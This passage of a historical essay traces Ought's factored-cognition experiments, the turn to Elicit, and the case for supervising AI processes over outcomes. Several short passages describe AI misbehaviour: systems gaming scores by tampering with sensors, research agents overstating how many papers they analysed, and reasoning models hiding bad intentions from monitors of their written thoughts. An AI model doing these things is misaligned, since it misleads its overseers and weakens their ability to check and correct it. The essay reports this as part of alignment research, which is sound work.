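Many participants evaluated several steps of the same tree, which could give them context they were not supposed to have. Ought asked them about this and discarded the judgments of those who said it had affected them. Ought also changed the instructions slightly during the experiment but didn't think this had made a meaningful difference. It recommended that future experimenters settle more of the design in advance and perhaps start with a simpler task, such as judging arguments about arithmetic.

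Shah wrote in the newsletter that he wouldn't read too much into the low accuracy at depth 2. He found it plausible that movie reviews were the problem and that judges would do better on questions with clearer answers. He may be right, and the ambiguous root claims support his explanation. But Ought wanted to help with questions that have no clear answers, and interpreting a reviewer's tone is one of the milder difficulties such questions involve.

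Ought said that comparing depth 1 more closely with greater depths was some of the most interesting work left to do. Evans (2020) shared the results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. A reader named Wei Dai later asked there what had happened with the further experiments.

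## Why did Ought end the human experiments, and how did Byun explain the new direction?

Ought stopped the human experiments at the end of 2019 and did not explain why at the time. Its leaders later said they stopped because language models could take over the participants' work and because they wanted to build a product. Neither reason implies that factored cognition had succeeded or failed. In 2022 Stuhlmüller and Byun justified the new direction more broadly, arguing that developers should supervise how AI systems reason and not just the results. Their argument depends on splitting up hard questions, which the experiments had not shown to work reliably.

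### The experiments stop

In its movie-review report of January 2020, Ought listed improvements to try next and gave no sign that the work was over. It then announced $3.8 million in donations, including $900,000 from Christiano, and wrote that it was working "mostly with human experts". Ought first mentioned that it had wrapped up factored evaluation at the end of 2019 when it announced a forecasting tool in October 2020. Lack of money was probably not the reason, since the donations included Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant.

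In his comment on Evans's LessWrong post, Wei Dai also asked what such inconclusive experiments implied for alignment schemes that rely on factored cognition. It was the only comment, and nobody at Ought replied to it there.

Ought's leaders came closer to an answer in a public question session in August 2022, when a reader asked whether anyone was still researching factored cognition. Byun, whose username is jungofthewon, replied, "Outside of Elicit, not sure." Stuhlmüller named people who wanted to work on it, including Sam Bowman at New York University, in a reply collected in *All of stuhlmueller's Comments + Replies*. An Ought co-founder had earlier called Elicit the natural continuation of the human experiments, because language models could now do the work. In these replies, Ought's leaders explained where the research went, but not what Ought thought the results implied.

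### From GPT-2 to forecasting

Ought's 2019 tests of GPT-2 had reached about 30% accuracy on the trivia questions, which came from the Complex Web Questions dataset. In a 2024 Latent Space interview, *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, Byun recalled telling Stuhlmüller at the time that he was wasting his time on a toy, and added that he had been right. Her doubts were reasonable at that accuracy, but the system could already do a little of the work that people did in the human experiments.

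Ought's next project was a forecasting tool, the first version of Elicit, which Byun announced on LessWrong. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) explains the choice. Judgmental forecasts rely on human reasoning because there is too little data to train a model, as with elections or new technologies. Many ordinary decisions also depend on them. A company deciding whether to spend $10 million on advertising needs to forecast its revenue with and without the advertisements. The advertising pays for itself if the difference is more than $10 million.

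In the first version of Elicit, users did nearly all the thinking. They entered probabilities for ranges of outcomes, and Elicit drew the resulting curve and showed what else their numbers implied. Ought planned for Elicit to learn from the reasoning steps that users recorded and eventually suggest whole decompositions. Users would then check individual parts of the reasoning even when they couldn't check all of it, much like the judges in factored evaluation.

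Ought justified this project at the time by saying that better forecasts would be useful in themselves and that forecasting would be a way to test delegating thought to machines safely. Ought's *delegate a forecast* describes the tool as an extension of its earlier work on delegating reasoning. Ought also wrote that good reasoning could not become abundant without automation because "human work is too expensive". This is the closest Ought came in 2020 to giving a reason for ending the experiments, and it is consistent with the problem of trees that grew too large to finish. But Ought was explaining why forecasting needed automation, not why it had stopped paying judges.

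Ought did not declare factored cognition a success or a failure. It expected that surpassing human forecasters would probably require "yet unproven approaches such as factored cognition, factored evaluation, or debate".

### GPT-3 and the research assistant

In December 2020, Byun, writing as jungofthewon (2020), invited LessWrong readers in *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant* to try new features built on GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2. A user could teach Elicit a task with a few examples and then have it perform that task on thousands of publications. One ready-made task broke a vague query into more concrete subquestions. In the 2022 question session, Ought explained that forecasters had needed more help with the research behind a forecast than with the forecasting software, so it had decided to help with the research.

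Stuhlmüller also told Latent Space in the 2024 interview that if good enough models had existed in 2017, Ought could have run the same experiments on them instead of on people. In the same interview, Byun said she and Stuhlmüller were both "product people at heart". She wanted to affect people's lives more directly than by publishing findings and waiting for someone else to build them into products.

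Both explanations are plausible, but the founders of a company with a product to promote gave them more than four years after the experiments ended. OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, about six months after Ought had stopped the experiments, so the release explains what Ought did next better than why the experiments ended, unless Ought was already counting on models to improve.

Byun saw a chance to continue the alignment research inside the product. By April 2021 she had proposed a test based on systematic reviews, in which researchers try to find and assess all the studies on a question. Writing as jungofthewon, she explained that two people usually read the titles and abstracts of 1,000 to 10,000 papers to narrow them down to about 50, and then two people read those 50 in full to decide which to include. Her test was whether GPT-3 could skip both stages and still choose as well as two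 experts who had read the whole papers.

She compared this to "sandwiching", in which non-experts try to get expert-level work out of a model and experts then check how they did. A screening test would have avoided one weakness of the movie-review experiment, where the correct answer was the opinion of the person who had written the claim. Reviewers of medical trials can make their choices independently and before anyone runs the model.

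Byun also described a way to check GPT-3's classifications without an expert. Suppose GPT-3 labels Harvard a "center for innovation". The user asks why, then asks whether the same reason applies to Microsoft, and then asks directly whether Microsoft is a center for innovation. If the answers conflict, at least one needs correcting. Ought could fine-tune the model until the answers agreed, although Byun didn't expect Ought to do this soon. The check can catch contradictions, but a model that is wrong about Harvard and Microsoft in the same way could still pass.

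### Supervise process, not outcomes

Stuhlmüller and Byun set out the general case in April 2022 in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They said it contained almost no new ideas and credited any new ones mostly to Christiano and Jonathan Uesato, a researcher at DeepMind. They distinguished two ways of building AI systems. With outcome-based supervision, developers train the whole system based on how well its final result scores. With process-based supervision, they break the task into steps that people can understand and supervise each step directly.

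One of their examples is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the deployment plan. They could not launch a thousand telescopes and keep the design that worked best. Similarly, a person wondering whether to take iron supplements could list the relevant studies, discard those with unsuitable participants or a high risk of bias, and summarise the rest. Someone else could check each step without knowing whether the supplements help.

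The short-term argument is about usefulness. Developers can easily train a model to predict what will happen in 30 minutes, but not in 30 years, because nobody can wait that long for the training data. Policy advice and alignment research have the same problem. Without another way to train models, AI would improve mainly at tasks with quick results, as in Christiano's fallback argument. Process-based supervision could help with the slower tasks because a person can judge each step without waiting for the final result.

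The long-term half concerns safety and starts from the problem with proxies that Christiano and colleagues had described. A capable enough system may raise its score more easily by tampering with a sensor or corrupting an institution than by doing the job well. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped to reduce this risk by building systems from parts with known roles and training each part to perform its role rather than to raise the overall score.

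They saw that such systems would face strong competition. Let θ stand for the settings of all the parts of a system and M(θ) for its score. Training each part for its own role produces one particular group of settings, θₚ. Training end to end can choose from all possible settings, including that one, so:

max M(θ) ≥ M(θₚ)

In principle, then, end-to-end training can always at least match the process-based system on the chosen score. It may also change what the parts do until nobody can interpret them separately. The inequality doesn't show whether the extra points are worth having, because they may come from exploiting the score. But a company that can measure only the score will find those points hard to give up. Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledged that end-to-end systems had already beaten more structured ones in computer vision and language processing.

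They hoped that process-based systems could protect themselves by rejecting any change that blurred the roles of their parts. A reader objected that the people running a system would have little reason to build in such a rule while under pressure to improve the results. Another doubted that complex process-based systems are easier to understand, since it may be easier to predict what a model trained for a known outcome will do than what thousands of lines of human-written code will do.

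Both halves of the argument also require people to reliably break long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own. Stuhlmüller and Byun called this the fundamental problem and identified it as factored cognition. They did not discuss the human experiments, although those had tested the same condition and judges had often disagreed about a single step.

### Wentworth's objection

In the summer of 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that Ought should have expected its experiments to fail. He called his argument a rant and warned that it was deliberately one-sided, but he raised a serious objection, which is that companies have always had strong reasons to divide up intellectual work and are still bad at it. A product designer who can also write code usually does better than a designer and an engineer working together, because each needs knowledge that only the other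 has. Good intentions don't solve this, since most people in slow bureaucracies are already trying to help.

Wentworth cited Relay, Ought's experiment with programming puzzles, as evidence. A participant had told him that people kept repeating each other's work, until someone ignored the shared notes and solved the puzzle alone. He praised Ought for running the experiment but thought the answer was already clear from everyday experience.

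Rohin Shah replied that copies of one AI model would have fewer conflicting aims than employees do. He added that developers would have to design an elaborate way of working together only once, whereas a company has to teach it to every employee. Before anyone played Relay, Shah had predicted that it would go badly, guessing that one hard puzzle would take a group more than 50 times as long as it would take him. Both men expected Relay's poor results, so the results can't settle their disagreement.

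Byun, posting as jungofthewon, replied in the same discussion that people could play an "endless and uninteresting game" of finding real-world examples for and against factorization. She said she would rather discuss how alignment researchers should update on new results. For instance, she asked what they could learn from preregistration, in which scientists publish their plans before collecting data.

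This was a useful suggestion, especially since Ought had chosen its percentiles and thresholds after seeing the movie-review data, but it does not answer Wentworth. The reply to Byun was that everyday examples are plentiful and free to collect. Factorization also has to work for most intellectual problems if people are to rely on it for aligning AI, so a steady supply of failures would be strong evidence against it. That standard is too strict for a literature-review tool, which only needs to split up one kind of task, but it is fair for the long-term half of Stuhlmüller and Byun's argument, which concerns AI systems that make most of the world's decisions.

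### Splitting questions about scientific papers

In January 2023, Ought published *Iterated Decomposition*, a study that tested decomposition with language models. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) started with a simple program for answering questions about papers, found the step where it went wrong, improved that step and repeated the cycle. To find the faulty steps, they built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), a tool that displays every call a program makes to a model. Byun is one of the seven authors and managed the project with Stuhlmüller, while others ran the case studies and wrote the paper.

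The first five tasks in the table concern randomised medical trials. "Adherence" means how well participants kept to their treatment. The last task uses QASPER, a set of questions about research papers on language processing.

| Task | Test answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments did the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
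| Which groups did each trial compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| What was the adherence in each group? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| QASPER questions | 100 | 38% | 69% |

Accuracy rose on every task, although in the second row, for example, the number of correct answers rose only from five to 13. The original program already had two steps, picking the most relevant paragraph and then answering from that paragraph alone, so the table doesn't compare splitting with not splitting. A better comparison for the placebo tasks is a program that put the paper into a single prompt. That program scored 69% and 30%.

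The placebo result also shows that splitting a question the way an expert would may not help. Reppert and colleagues had the program list the groups in each trial and ask whether any received a placebo, as they would have done themselves, but this contributed almost nothing. Nearly all the improvement came from asking the same question about every paragraph and combining the answers. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on the first task but only 10% on the second.

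Most of the gains came from giving the model the right text. The original program wrongly reported 51 times that a paper did not mention adherence, and each time it had picked a paragraph without the answer. These gains may not carry over to newer models that can read a whole paper. The developers also always had the correct answers while they improved the programs, so the study could not show whether people can supervise reasoning when they don't know the answer, which is what the human experiments were meant to test.

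Reppert and colleagues also reviewed earlier evidence on decomposition. Press and colleagues had found that models got the overall question wrong about 40% of the time even when they answered every subquestion correctly. Ought's judges had faced a similar problem with the claim about the banned film. Uesato and colleagues had compared process and outcome supervision on mathematical word problems, and found that process supervision made the steps more accurate but needed more human labelling. Reppert and colleagues thought process-based systems were ahead in early 2023 because complex tasks still needed several calls to a model. They expected outcome-based training to "eventually crush" process supervision on performance unless the infrastructure improved.

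### Elicit after 2023

Elicit left Ought in September 2023 and became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) with $9 million in seed funding. In the 2024 interview, Byun described the human experiments as a simulation of a future in which AI systems read far more than the people checking their work. She told Latent Space that Elicit applied the lesson by breaking an expert's procedure into small steps and training models on each one, so developers could see where something went wrong.

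By June 2026, outcome-based training had largely become standard for the models themselves. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*, Stuhlmüller said that all the models were trained on outcomes. He described an informal test in which Elicit's team asked several AI research agents to analyse about 100 papers. When asked how many they had read, models admitted that they had not analysed all 100. Someone who looked only at the finished report could have missed this. The host, Nathan Labenz, raised a problem with process-based supervision too. Research on reasoning models had found that penalising bad intentions in their written thoughts can teach them to hide those intentions and still misbehave. Splitting the work among separate model calls avoids part of this problem, because a second call that receives only the first one's written reasoning has to rely on it. But the work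 has to be split well, as the 2026 study of Twitter rumours showed.

Elicit now combines the two approaches. Its agents run on outcome-trained models but write their plans in a programming language that the company designed, and the software carries out each plan as written. Byun said the aim was to keep the process transparent without being "overly deterministic", which would waste the abilities of newer models. According to her, a user can run a process on 10,000 documents and know that the 9,999th gets the same treatment as the fifth. This guarantees that the model considers every document, but it can still misjudge some of them.

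Byun has also changed her mind about how people should check a model's work. She told The Cognitive Revolution that the team learned from building ICE that going through the steps in order is inefficient and "doesn't really scale". She now wants more independent checks, such as whether the conclusions contradict each other and how much they change when the inputs change.
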